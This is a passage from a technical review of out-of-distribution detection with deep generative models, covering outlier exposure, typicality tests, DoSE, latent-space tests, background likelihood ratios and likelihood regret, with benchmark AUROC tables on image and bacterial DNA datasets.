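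### Training on examples of outliers

In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich changed the training instead of the score. They first trained a PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 in the usual way, then continued for two passes with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures from the web. They removed every image that also appears in CIFAR. For each pair of an in-distribution image and an outlier, the added loss was

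max{0, number of pixels + NLL(x_in) − NLL(x_out)}

The loss is zero once the outlier's negative log-likelihood (NLL) is higher than the familiar image's by at least one unit per pixel. Suppose the images have 1,024 pixels and the familiar one has an NLL of 6,300. An outlier with an NLL of 6,000 then incurs a loss of 1,324, while one at 7,400 incurs none. Unlike maximum likelihood, which only rewards a high density on the training images, this loss directly penalises the model for assigning the outlier a higher likelihood than the familiar image.

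The AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.158 to 0.758, although the outliers were general web pictures rather than house numbers. The average over eight kinds of test data rose from 0.658 to 0.837. The detector would still be hard to use in practice, because catching 95% of the house numbers meant falsely flagging 86.9% of CIFAR-10 images, down from 98.8%.

The method also worked for language models trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The extra loss trained the model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens on outlier text from Wikipedia. The average AUROC rose from 0.812 to 0.992 for a model that predicted words, and from 0.775 to 0.863 for one that predicted characters.

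Outlier exposure needs examples of abnormal data, which density models were supposed to make unnecessary. Bishop had treated the unknown density of novel inputs as a constant, and outlier exposure replaces that constant with a sample that somebody has to choose. Choi and colleagues had objected to the same requirement in classifiers trained on anomalies. In their own test on credit card fraud, a classifier trained on known frauds had an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.946 for a density model trained only on normal transactions, but the frauds in the test came from the same source as those in training. Morningstar and colleagues added that a model trained on particular outliers fits them too closely and may be confidently wrong about others.

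Hendrycks and his co-authors had anticipated part of this objection by testing only on kinds of outliers that they had not used in training. Their experiments with classifiers suggest that the variety of the training outliers matters more than their resemblance to the eventual anomalies. Using photographs of natural scenes as outliers made a house-number classifier better at detecting emojis, whereas training on images with added noise helped a classifier detect little besides that noise. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, using 30 categories of outlier images instead of ten raised the average precision-recall score from 78.5% to 85.1%, and further categories barely helped.

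The density model's results were more uneven. After training on web pictures, PixelCNN++ reached an AUROC of 0.893 on photographs of scenes, but only 0.565, little better than chance, on noise in which every value is one of two extremes. That noise looks nothing like CIFAR-10 or the web pictures.

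## Typical sets and the typicality test (2019)

In June 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues proposed that a detector should flag inputs whose likelihood is either much higher or much lower than usual, whereas WAIC and outlier exposure had both kept Bishop's assumption that an anomalous input should get a low score. Their proposal rests on the typical set, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 when he founded information theory.

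### Where samples fall

For the earlier source, which emits A three times in four and B otherwise, the most probable sequence of 16 symbols is sixteen As, with a probability of 1%. Any particular sequence of twelve As and four Bs is 81 times less probable, but there are 1,820 of them, and together they have a probability of 22.5%. Each of these takes 12.98 bits to encode, which is exactly 16 times the source's entropy of 0.811 bits. The sequence of sixteen As takes only 6.64 bits, so it is far from typical even though it is the most probable.

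In general, a batch of N inputs belongs to the typical set of a distribution p with entropy H if

| −(1/N) · Σ log p(xₙ) − H | ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. By the law of large numbers, a batch of independent samples from p almost certainly meets this condition once N is large enough. A single image can behave like a long sequence too, because it contains thousands of values.

The standard Gaussian in d dimensions is the usual example. At a distance r from the centre,

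−log p(x) = (d/2) · log 2π + r²/2

and the entropy is (d/2) · log 2π + d/2. The difference between them is (r² − d)/2, which is zero when r = √d. For an image of 3,072 values, that radius is 55.4. The log-density at the centre is 1,536 nats above the typical value. Among samples, the log-density has a standard deviation of only √(d/2), or about 39 nats, so the centre is 39 standard deviations from the average. Nearly all samples lie in a thin shell between radii of about 53 and 58.

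Samples rarely fall near the centre because there is so little volume there. The volume of a thin shell grows in proportion to r^(d−1), so the log-probability of finding a sample at radius r is, up to a constant, (d − 1) · log r − r²/2. Moving from a radius of 27.7 to 55.4 lowers the log-density by 1,152 nats but raises the log-volume by 2,129, a net gain of 977. Further out, the density falls faster than the volume grows. From 55.4 to 60, the log-density falls by 264 nats and the log-volume rises by only about 244.

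Nalisnick and colleagues illustrated this with a Gaussian centred on a plain mid-grey image. That image has the highest density, but samples never resemble it. They conjectured that deep generative models behave the same way, since their FashionMNIST model gave an all-black image the highest density of any input they tried but never generated one. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath disputed this explanation in 2021 and attributed the problem to estimation error.

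A single Gaussian can't explain the size of the effect, though. The peak log-density of any Gaussian is only d/2 nats above its average, or 0.72 BPD for these images. In the 2018 experiment, house numbers scored 1.075 BPD better than CIFAR-10 test images, and the flat grey image scored 2.875 BPD better.

Whether the typical set is a shell with an empty middle also depends on the number of dimensions. In *The typical set and its relevance to Bayesian computation* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman simulated a Gaussian in ten dimensions. A tolerance of 5 nats was enough to include 97% of the samples, but it also included the peak. Gelman also pointed out that transforming the variables nonlinearly changes the typical set. A different brightness scale could therefore change which images count as typical.

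### The test

Nobody can work out the typical set of a neural network by hand, so Nalisnick and colleagues turned the definition into a statistical test for a batch of M inputs. An engineer does the following before deployment:

1. Compute the negative log-likelihood of every training image. The average, Ĥ, serves as the estimate of the entropy.
2. Draw 50 batches of M images from held-out validation data, with replacement, and record how far each batch's average negative log-likelihood is from Ĥ.
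3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these distances.

The detector averages the negative log-likelihood over each batch and flags the whole batch if that average differs from Ĥ by more than the threshold in either direction. With the 2018 figures for CIFAR-10, Ĥ would be 3.386 BPD. A batch of house numbers averaging 2.389 is 0.997 away, while a batch of CIFAR-10 test images averaging 3.464 is 0.078 away. Any threshold between those two distances would flag the house numbers and not the CIFAR-10 images.

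Resampling the validation data (the bootstrap) adapts the threshold to the batch size M. Averages over larger batches vary less, so the threshold shrinks as M grows and the test can detect smaller differences. Using validation data also accounts for overfitting, which leads the model to assign slightly higher likelihoods to training images than to new images from the same source.

In theory, the test should estimate entropy from images the model generates, because the typical set belongs to the model, but it uses the training images instead. Nalisnick and colleagues tried generated images and got worse results. With a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the test flagged no NotMNIST batches of 25 when it used generated images and all of them when it used training images. The training average measures the entropy of the data plus the model's KL divergence from the data, not the model's entropy. In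 practice, the test checks whether new inputs have the same average likelihood as the training data.

### Results by batch size

The table gives the share of OOD batches that the test flagged. It wrongly flagged between 0% and 5% of in-distribution batches.

| Model and training data | OOD data | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
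| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 37% | 94% | 96% |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% |

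With batches of ten, the typicality test solved the best-known case completely. But an ordinary t-test comparing average likelihoods did almost as well with batches of 10 or 25. With batches of two, the t-test flagged 44% of SVHN batches for the CIFAR-10 Glow, slightly more than the typicality test, but only 23% of MNIST batches for PixelCNN and 20% for the VAE. Most of the improvement over Bishop's method therefore seems to come from averaging over batches and treating high likelihoods as suspicious, which hardly require the theory of typical sets.

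A more literal use of the Gaussian shell did much worse. Nalisnick and colleagues mapped images into Glow's latent space and checked whether the vectors lay near radius √d, an idea that Choi and colleagues had already tried. For the CIFAR-10 model, the check flagged only 35% of SVHN batches of 25. For the FashionMNIST model, it flagged 96% of NotMNIST batches of two but no MNIST batches of any size. One possible reason is that flows do not turn the data into perfectly Gaussian noise. The radius also leaves out the log-determinant, which may contain useful information.

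The test assumes that all M inputs in a batch come from the same source, which seriously limits its use in practice. If one image in a batch of 25 is 1 BPD away from the average and the rest are ordinary, the batch average moves by only 0.04 BPD. Catching a single strange input among many normal ones requires a test that works on one input.

### Data with a matching average

Larger batches do not help when the OOD data have the same average likelihood as the training data. The average negative log-likelihood of the OOD data is their entropy plus the model's KL divergence from them, and the test fails whenever this sum equals Ĥ, whatever the size of each term. For house numbers, the CIFAR-10 model's KL divergence is at least 0.332 BPD. If it were about 1.4 BPD instead, their average would match that of CIFAR-10, and the test would miss them even though the model fit them much worse. Caterini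 and Loaiza-Ganem criticise the typical-set approach on these grounds, because it accounts for the entropy of the training data but not that of the incoming data.

Nalisnick and colleagues found real examples with a Glow trained on CelebA, where the likelihood distributions for faces, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 all peaked at nearly the same value. The average for the OOD images was closer to Ĥ than the average for unseen faces, so any threshold that rejected the OOD images would also have rejected the faces. Likelihoods under PixelCNN and the VAE overlapped less.

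The choice of model mattered just as much when FashionMNIST was the training data. The VAE version of the test flagged 99% of NotMNIST batches of two, while the PixelCNN version flagged 1% even with batches of 25. The PixelCNN did contain information that could separate the two datasets, because a different test, which compared the gradients of its log-likelihood with respect to the pixels, flagged every NotMNIST batch of ten. However, that test flagged only 27% of MNIST batches of the same size, and it needs access to training data while in use.

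CIFAR-100 was hard for another reason. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches even at M = 150. Nalisnick and colleagues say that this is because CIFAR-10 is a subset of CIFAR-100. They had proved that the test can fail when the OOD data's typical set lies inside the model's, but here the model's typical set would lie inside that of the OOD data. A simpler explanation is that both datasets come from 80 Million Tiny Images and have similar low-level statistics.

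### Testing one image at a time

Morningstar and colleagues derived a bound that helps explain why small batches are difficult:

P(in-distribution batch falls outside the band) ≤ [KL² + Var(log-likelihood)/M] / ε²

KL is the divergence of the model from the data, and the variance is taken over in-distribution images. At M = 25, the variance term is a twenty-fifth of its value for a single image. Maximum likelihood training reduces the KL divergence but is not designed to reduce the variance, so the band for single images can still be very wide even when the model has an excellent test score.

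For photographs, the variance is large. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* that the known guarantees of a thin shell cover only special families of distributions, which do not describe typical image datasets. When Bomatter and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with SVHN, both the most likely and the least likely images came from CIFAR-10. A single-image typicality test gave its highest anomaly scores to in-distribution images, namely CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds.

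Even so, testing for likelihoods that are too high as well as too low helps a lot when OOD data gets much higher likelihoods than in-distribution data. In experiments by Morningstar and colleagues, it raised the AUROC for a CIFAR-10 Glow on single SVHN images from 0.064 to 0.870. But it made detection worse where low likelihood had been a good signal, lowering the AUROC from 0.914 to 0.848 on CelebA and from 0.794 to 0.754 on small ImageNet images. Across all their pairs of datasets, plain likelihood had a better average rank than typicality (2.2 against 2.7) because most of the pairs were easy.

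Their own method, density-of-states estimation (DoSE), extends typicality to several measurements. The name comes from physics, where the density of states counts a system's configurations at a given energy. For Glow, the method uses the log-likelihood, the latent term and the log-determinant. It computes all three for the training images, fits a smooth curve to the distribution of each, and scores a new image by adding the log-densities of its three values under those curves. A low total means at least one measurement is unusual. A variant replaces the separate curves with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training images using all the measurements jointly.

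Suppose faces have a latent term near −4,000 and a log-determinant near 9,000, while photographs of animals have −4,300 and 9,300. Both sums are 5,000, so the likelihood cannot separate the two datasets, but either term alone can. Something like this happened with CelebA and CIFAR-10. Single-image typicality reached an AUROC of 0.634, the version of DoSE with separate curves 0.861, and the support vector machine 0.949. Nalisnick and colleagues had called the overlap in likelihoods a fundamental limitation, but for this pair, keeping the two terms separate could avoid it.

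On SVHN, DoSE with separate curves raised the AUROC for the CIFAR-10 Glow to 0.973. It still mostly failed to detect changes of content, scoring 0.569 on CIFAR-100 and 0.533 on upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs, both close to chance.

Researchers have since adapted single-input typicality to diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. *SCOPED* (2025) is one example, and *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a statistic that compares the slope of the log-density with its curvature:

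T(x) = ‖∇ log p(x)‖² / (−Tr ∇² log p(x))

For a standard Gaussian, the statistic equals r²/d, so it is 0 at the centre and about 1 on the shell. For other distributions its typical value may not be 1, but in practice it is fairly consistent on in-distribution data and deviates from that value on OOD data. It does not require an estimate of the entropy.

### Looking for leftover patterns

An input can lie exactly on the shell and still be nothing like a sample. Wang and colleagues give the example of a d-dimensional vector that repeats one pair of numbers whose squares add up to 2. Its squared length is d, so a test of the radius accepts it, although a Gaussian sample would practically never repeat itself this way.

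Their alternative looks for patterns in prediction errors. The test subtracts an autoregressive model's prediction of each pixel value from the actual value and divides by the standard deviation of the error. If the model is right, the errors on in-distribution images are white noise, meaning that they have unit variance and no correlation with each other. On unfamiliar images, the model leaves some structure unexplained, which should show up as correlations. The Box–Pierce statistic adds these up:

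Q = d · Σ ρ̂ₗ²

where ρ̂ₗ is the correlation between errors l positions apart, and the sum covers L different distances. For white noise, Q/L is close to 1. If the image has 3,072 values, L is 10 and a single correlation is 0.2, Q/L is at least 12. For images, Wang and colleagues used only distances that correspond to vertical steps. Because the test needs accurate average predictions but not a full density, it should tolerate more modelling error than a likelihood test.

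With PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on SVHN was 0.16 for likelihood, 0.69 for a two-sided likelihood test and 0.83 for the white-noise test. But for a related model trained on a small version of ImageNet, the white-noise test reached only 0.62 on SVHN, compared with 0.93 for the two-sided test.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the neural network with a multivariate Gaussian fitted to the pixels. Its likelihood failed in the same way, with an AUROC of 0.02 on SVHN, so the reversal does not require a deep network. The white-noise test built on this Gaussian reached 0.95, better than the PixelCNN++ version. If a linear model can separate these datasets, success on them is weak evidence that a detector recognises unfamiliar content.

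They therefore built a harder comparison between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, removing most animals and all vehicles from CIFAR-100 so that the images differed in subject but not in style. The PixelCNN++ test fell to 0.58 and the linear test to 0.60. Applying the linear test to what a VAE failed to reconstruct gave 0.84, while the VAE's likelihood gave about 0.5. The advantage was not consistent on synthetic images with smaller differences in content. Wang and colleagues suggest that detectors may have to be designed for particular problems.

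In another experiment, they used a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 as the known true distribution. They made outliers by setting half of its hidden code to zero, which moves the code towards the centre of its Gaussian. The VAE gave these outliers higher likelihoods than ordinary samples, so a model that learned the distribution accurately should do the same. They trained a PixelCNN++ and an energy-based model, a network that learns an unnormalised density, on 80,000 samples. Both gave the outliers higher likelihoods, but the energy-based model's likelihoods for outliers and ordinary samples overlapped much more than they should have. Some energy-based models had earlier given images of house numbers low likelihoods, which seemed to show that they were good models. This result suggests that such rankings can come from a model's built-in biases where it has no data.

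### Goodness of fit in 2026

Bomatter and colleagues also used the latent space of flows, but with a more demanding test than the radius. Their model turns an image into 3,072 numbers, which should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian if the image is in-distribution. The Anderson–Darling statistic sorts the numbers and measures how far their distribution is from a bell curve. A second statistic divides the standard deviation of the numbers' power spectrum by its mean, which gives about 1 for white noise and more when the numbers contain repeating patterns. The detector converts each result to a percentile among in-distribution images and uses the higher percentile as its score.

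The AUROCs below are for single images, all scored with the same kind of flow-matching model:

| Training data → OOD data | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | Latent-space test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN → CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
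| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA → SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

When a model is trained on CIFAR-10, the typicality test does worse than chance at detecting faces as out-of-distribution. The faces' likelihoods cluster near the CIFAR-10 average, while those of CIFAR-10 images are widely spread, so the faces look more typical than the training images. DoSE's advantage over typicality is much smaller here than in the original Glow experiments, which suggests that the advantage depends on the model.

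The likelihood AUROC of 0.496 on faces is far below the 0.914 that Morningstar and colleagues measured, and image resizing may be part of the reason. Bomatter and colleagues shrank the faces to 32 by 32 pixels instead of enlarging the CIFAR-10 images, because enlarged images are blurry and easy to detect. They cite a diffusion-based detector whose AUROC on this pair of datasets fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when its developers made the same change.

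On CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of artificial corruption, the latent-space test averaged 0.85, compared with 0.78 for DoSE, 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for likelihood. It did worst on reduced contrast, scoring 0.60 to typicality's 0.69. It also gives high anomaly scores to some ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs with large plain backgrounds, because the flow fails to turn those areas into Gaussian noise. Typicality and DoSE are still used as baselines, for example in Bomatter and Gouk's *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), which concerns recordings of the brain's electrical activity.

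*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhumika, Vidhya and Krishnan, 2026) also tests batches. It uses probabilistic circuits, which build a complicated distribution by adding and multiplying simple ones. Every node in the circuit gives a likelihood for some subset of the variables. The test averages the likelihoods at many nodes over a batch and measures the distance between these averages and those the circuit predicts. The circuit's structure makes it possible to calculate the predictions exactly and to derive an approximate threshold without held-out data.

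On five tabular datasets, the test flagged 71.6% of OOD batches of ten, while typicality flagged 35.2%. For batches of 100, the rates were 98.7% and 60.8%. The test did not help with single OOD inputs. At a target false-alarm rate of 5%, it flagged 4.0% of them, while typicality flagged 11.9%.

Large batches caused a different problem, false alarms. With 1,000 inputs per batch, the circuit test wrongly flagged 17.8% of in-distribution batches, and typicality flagged 75.3%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to typicality, since Bhumika and colleagues calibrated it on samples from the circuit, whereas Nalisnick and colleagues had used real validation data. But any test that compares inputs with the model's distribution will flag in-distribution batches because of the model's own errors if the batches are large enough. On full-size MNIST digits, which are harder to model than the tables, the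 circuit test's false-alarm rate at that batch size was 82.3%.

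## Background statistics and likelihood ratios (2019–2020)

The typicality test still measured only the likelihood but changed the rule for flagging an input. In the same month, June 2019, Ren and colleagues proposed comparing the likelihoods from two models. They argued that an image's likelihood comes mostly from its background, the plain, predictable parts that have little to do with its subject. An OOD image with a lot of background can then get a high likelihood even if the model predicts its subject badly. To correct for this, they subtracted the log-likelihood under a second model, which had learned only the background, from the first model's log-likelihood.

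### Where the likelihood comes from

The clearest evidence came from FashionMNIST and MNIST, where the black background pixels have the value zero. For a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST, the correlation between an image's log-likelihood and its share of zero pixels was 0.85. The clothing images with the highest likelihoods were mostly sandals and the digits were mostly ones, both of which leave much of the frame empty.

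Ren and colleagues also mapped how much each pixel contributes to an image's log-likelihood, and found that the black areas dominated in both datasets. After a run of black pixels, another black pixel is easy to predict and barely lowers the log-likelihood. This fits the 2018 finding that an all-black image had a higher likelihood than any real dataset.

The maps are stronger evidence than the correlation, because images with more black also tend to contain smaller and simpler objects. There is less evidence for photographs, which don't divide as cleanly into background and object. Ren and colleagues showed maps only for the CIFAR-10 images with the highest likelihoods, where background areas again contributed heavily. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) offers some later support, reporting that the choice of training dataset has surprisingly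 little effect on how models rank datasets by likelihood. That would make sense if much of the likelihood depends on features that image datasets share.

### Deriving the ratio

Suppose an input x consists of a background part x_B and a content part x_S, and that the two are independent. Then

p(x) = p(x_B) · p(x_S)

Let p_θ be the main model and p_θ₀ the background model. The logarithm of their likelihood ratio is

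LLR(x) = log p_θ(x) − log p_θ₀(x)

= [log p_θ(x_B) − log p_θ₀(x_B)] + [log p_θ(x_S) − log p_θ₀(x_S)]

The first assumption is that both models predict the background equally well, which makes the first bracket roughly zero. The second is that the main model concentrates its probability more sharply on content like that in the training data. The second bracket is then large for familiar content and small for unfamiliar, so the detector flags inputs with a low ratio. Nobody has to mark which pixels are background, because the subtraction uses only the two totals.

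For example, suppose the main model gives a clothing image a log-likelihood of −100 for the background and −1,500 for the content, and the background model gives it −100 and −1,800. The image's total under the main model is −1,600, and its log-likelihood ratio, which is the main model's total minus the background model's, is 300. If a digit gets −200 and −700 from the main model and −200 and −720 from the background model, its total is −900 and its ratio is 20. The digit's log-likelihood is then 700 nats higher than the clothing image's, but its ratio is 280 nats lower. These totals are close to the real averages, and the real ratios also clustered near zero for digits and were mostly positive for clothing.

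Background and content are not independent, since the outline of a shoe, for example, determines where the background begins. Autoregressive models avoid part of this problem because the chain rule splits the log-likelihood into a sum over pixels without assuming independence. But the prediction for a background pixel still depends on any content that came before it, so the two models must also agree on their predictions for background pixels that follow content.

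### Training a model of the background

The background model has the same architecture as the main model but trains on corrupted data. Each input value has a probability μ of being replaced with a random one, drawn from the 256 brightness levels for images or the four letters for DNA. These replacements break up shapes but preserve more general statistics. An optional penalty on large weights, with strength λ, further limits how much detailed structure the network learns. Ren and colleagues found that replacement rates of 10% to 20% worked well in most experiments, though the best rate for FashionMNIST was usually 30%.

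The corruption means the first assumption cannot hold exactly. A perfect model of images with 30% random substitutions would never give a black pixel a probability above about 0.70, even where the main model is nearly certain. At such pixels, the two models' log-likelihoods differ by about 0.36 nats. The ranking of images is preserved only if the difference is similar across pixels, so that it adds about the same amount to every image's score.

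The table gives average AUROCs from the experiments by Ren and colleagues. The last column is for bacterial DNA.

| Score | FashionMNIST → MNIST | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | Known → new bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.089 | 0.095 | 0.626 |
| Ratio, random substitution only | 0.973 | 0.931 | 0.732 |
| Ratio, with weight penalty | 0.994 | 0.930 | 0.755 |
| Distance to nearest class in a classifier | 0.942 | 0.728 | 0.525 |
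| Ensemble of 20 classifiers | 0.857 | 0.946 | 0.695 |
| Classifier for clean against corrupted inputs | 0.455 | 0.508 | 0.635 |

The likelihood ratio reversed both of the best-known failures on images. On SVHN, the ensemble of classifiers did slightly better, but unlike the ratio, it needed class labels for the training images.

The classifier's result in the last row is puzzling given the theory. A classifier trained perfectly on equal numbers of clean and corrupted images would have log-odds equal to the log-likelihood ratio between the two distributions, so it should rank images as the ratio does. In practice, the classifier did no better than guessing on either image task, even with corruption rates of at most 10%. Ren and colleagues suggest that a classifier learns features that detect corruption well but generalise poorly to real OOD data. If so, the ratio's success depends on how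 density models behave on images unlike those in either training set, which the derivation does not cover.

### Bacteria discovered after the training data

The work began with a problem in diagnosing infections such as sepsis. Doctors can sequence DNA from a patient's blood and classify it by type of bacteria, but Ren and colleagues cite estimates that 60% to 80% of bacterial sequences belong to species nobody has identified. A classifier will still assign these sequences to known types.

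They built a test from 11,672 bacterial genomes in a public database, using the genus as the class and the date of discovery to separate familiar from unfamiliar data:

- The training data came from ten genera discovered before 2011, including *Escherichia*, *Salmonella* and *Staphylococcus*.
- The OOD data for choosing settings came from 60 genera discovered between 2011 and 2016.
- The OOD data for the final test came from another 60 genera, discovered after 2016.

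The in-distribution test data came from newly sequenced genomes of the ten original genera, so no genome appeared in both training and testing. The researchers cut all the genomes into pieces of 250 letters, a common length for sequencing machines, and sampled 100,000 pieces per genus. This design is much closer to real use than pairing photographs with images of house numbers, because a deployed system would receive this kind of unfamiliar data.

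The density model was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sequence one letter at a time. It predicted the next letter correctly 45% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its likelihoods barely separated old genera from new ones, though they were not higher overall for the new ones.

Here the confounding background statistic was GC-content, the percentage of a sequence's letters that are G or C. It ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria, and related bacteria tend to have similar values. The likelihood depended heavily on GC-content, so a sequence from a new genus could receive a higher likelihood than one from a known genus, even if it contained none of the patterns typical of the known genera.

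The likelihood ratio was roughly independent of GC-content and raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755, the best result in the comparison but a modest one for a medical test. At a true-positive rate of 80%, the false-positive rate fell from 66.1% to 47.4%.

The likelihood ratio tended to detect a new genus better when it was more different from the known ones. Its AUROC for a genus had a correlation of 0.57 with the genetic distance to the nearest training genus, compared with 0.28 for the classifier ensemble. The two methods were also weak on different genera. The ratio did better on *Plantactinospora* (0.656 against 0.412), while the ensemble did better on *Plesiomonas* (0.814 against 0.646).

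### Likelihood regret

Ren and colleagues tested only autoregressive models. When Xiao, Yan and Amit tried the background ratio on VAEs for *Likelihood Regret* (2020), it reached an AUROC of 0.924 with FashionMNIST and MNIST but only 0.265 with CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They give two reasons for the low score. A VAE's short hidden vector, z, smooths out the background and weakens the contrast between the two models. VAE likelihoods also differ less between datasets. The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN was 0.49 BPD for their VAE, compared with 1.40 for Glow and 1.18 for PixelCNN.

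Their alternative uses the VAE's encoder, which training adjusts to work well on average over the training images. Likelihood regret measures how much the bound on the log-likelihood improves when the encoder is refitted to one image, with the decoder held fixed:

regret(x) = best bound for x after refitting − bound for x from the trained encoder

For a familiar image, the trained encoder should already be nearly optimal, so the regret is small. If refitting raises the likelihood bound from −105 to −102, the regret is 3. An unfamiliar image might start at −80 and rise to −50. Its bound is higher both before and after refitting, but its regret of 30 marks it as anomalous.

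The definition of the bound explains why a high likelihood does not hide such an image. The bound equals log p(x) minus the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution over z and the true posterior p(z | x). Refitting the encoder does not change log p(x), so it cancels:

regret(x) = KL(trained encoder ‖ posterior) − KL(refitted encoder ‖ posterior)

In theory, regret measures only how badly the encoder's first guess fits the image. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues used a tighter bound that averages over many samples of z. With unlimited samples, this bound would equal log p(x) for any reasonable encoder and the regret would disappear, so the method relies on the bound staying somewhat loose.

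They refitted the encoder with 100 steps of gradient-based optimisation per image. These are the AUROCs for some of their VAEs:

| Training data → OOD data | Likelihood | Background ratio | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.201 | 0.924 | 0.988 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.193 | 0.265 | 0.875 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.465 | 0.447 | 0.714 |
| CIFAR-10 → flat colours | 0.258 | 0.470 | 0.974 |
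| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.982 | 0.936 | 0.924 |

Across the 14 pairs with FashionMNIST or CIFAR-10 as training data, the average AUROC was 0.59 for likelihood, 0.77 for the background ratio and 0.94 for regret. Regret was weakest on faces and on LSUN, a set of scene photographs, where it scored 0.691. It can also do slightly worse than plain likelihood where likelihood already works (last row).

Refitting only the encoder is essential. When Xiao and colleagues refitted the decoder as well, the AUROC on SVHN fell to 0.195, because a decoder can learn to reproduce almost any single image, whether or not it is in-distribution. The size of the VAE mattered less, though quadrupling the number of channels in its layers lowered the AUROC on SVHN from 0.875 to 0.79. The larger VAE overfitted the training data, which also increases the regret of new CIFAR-10 images.

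Refitting took less than 0.3 seconds per image in these experiments. In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) object that refitting has to run separately for every input and takes a lot of computation with the much larger VAEs needed for complex data.

### The ratio with other models and settings

Later comparisons suggest that the background ratio's high scores depend heavily on the model and tuning. In mid-2020, Morningstar and colleagues, two of whom had co-written the original ratio paper, tested it with a fixed substitution rate of 15%, the middle of the recommended range.

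| Study | Training data → OOD data | Model | Substitution rate | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | FashionMNIST → MNIST | PixelCNN++ | Tuned | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| Xiao and colleagues | FashionMNIST → MNIST | VAE | Best of three | 0.201 | 0.924 |
| Morningstar and colleagues | FashionMNIST → MNIST | VAE | 15% | 0.931 | 0.503 |
| Ren and colleagues | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | PixelCNN++ | Tuned | 0.095 | 0.930 |
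| Xiao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | VAE | Best of three | 0.193 | 0.265 |
| Morningstar and colleagues | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | Glow | 15% | 0.064 | 0.064 |

Over all dataset pairs, the likelihood ratio had the worst average rank of the methods compared, 4.19, while plain likelihood had 2.2. For the Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio's AUROC was within 0.001 of the likelihood's on all eight kinds of OOD data, so subtracting the background model's log-likelihood had practically no effect. One possible reason is that a flow trained on images full of random pixels has to spread its density so widely that its scores hardly differ between clean images.

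For VAEs, the ratio often made detection worse. With a VAE trained on MNIST, plain likelihood detected random noise perfectly, but the ratio scored below 0.3. Morningstar and colleagues acknowledge that VAEs may violate the method's assumptions by not dividing the likelihood into background and content as autoregressive models do. They also did not tune the rate, which puts the ratio at a disadvantage but resembles a deployment where nobody has examples of future anomalies.

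### Choosing what counts as anomalous

Ren and colleagues chose their settings using OOD data different from the final test data. They used NotMNIST letters for the clothing model, greyscale CIFAR-10 images for the CIFAR-10 model, and the earlier-discovered genera for the bacteria model. On NotMNIST, the AUROC ranged from 0.358 with 10% substitution and no weight penalty to 0.798 with 30% substitution and a strong penalty.

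They also tried tuning without real OOD data, using clothing images with 2% of their pixels replaced as artificial anomalies. The best settings on these images were 10% substitution and the strong penalty, which then detected MNIST digits with an AUROC of 0.958. They took this as a sign that the settings are easy to tune, but the same settings had scored only 0.414 on NotMNIST letters, which is worse than guessing.

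The genome model was less sensitive to the choice of settings. Most combinations gave an AUROC above 0.7 on the validation genera, and tuning on artificially mutated sequences selected the same combination as tuning on real new bacteria. The mutation rate had a biological basis, since bacteria in the same family share about 90% of their sequence in the comparison Ren and colleagues used. There is no comparable basis for choosing how much to corrupt photographs.

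Havtorn and colleagues criticise the method because designing the corruption requires knowing how the two datasets differ. The same objection applies to other reference models, such as the image compressor in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) or a model trained on a broad collection of images. A likelihood ratio is the best possible test when its denominator is the true distribution of the OOD data, but these reference models are only guesses about what the test should ignore.

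Ignoring the background can be the wrong choice. Wang and colleagues give the example of X-rays from different hospitals, which may have low-level differences that affect a diagnostic model even though they show the same kinds of patients and diseases. An engineer may want to detect those differences, but a background model could remove them from the score. Among ordinary clothing images, the ratio gave its lowest scores to rare patterns such as striped dresses and sandals with high straps, so these would be among the first false alarms.

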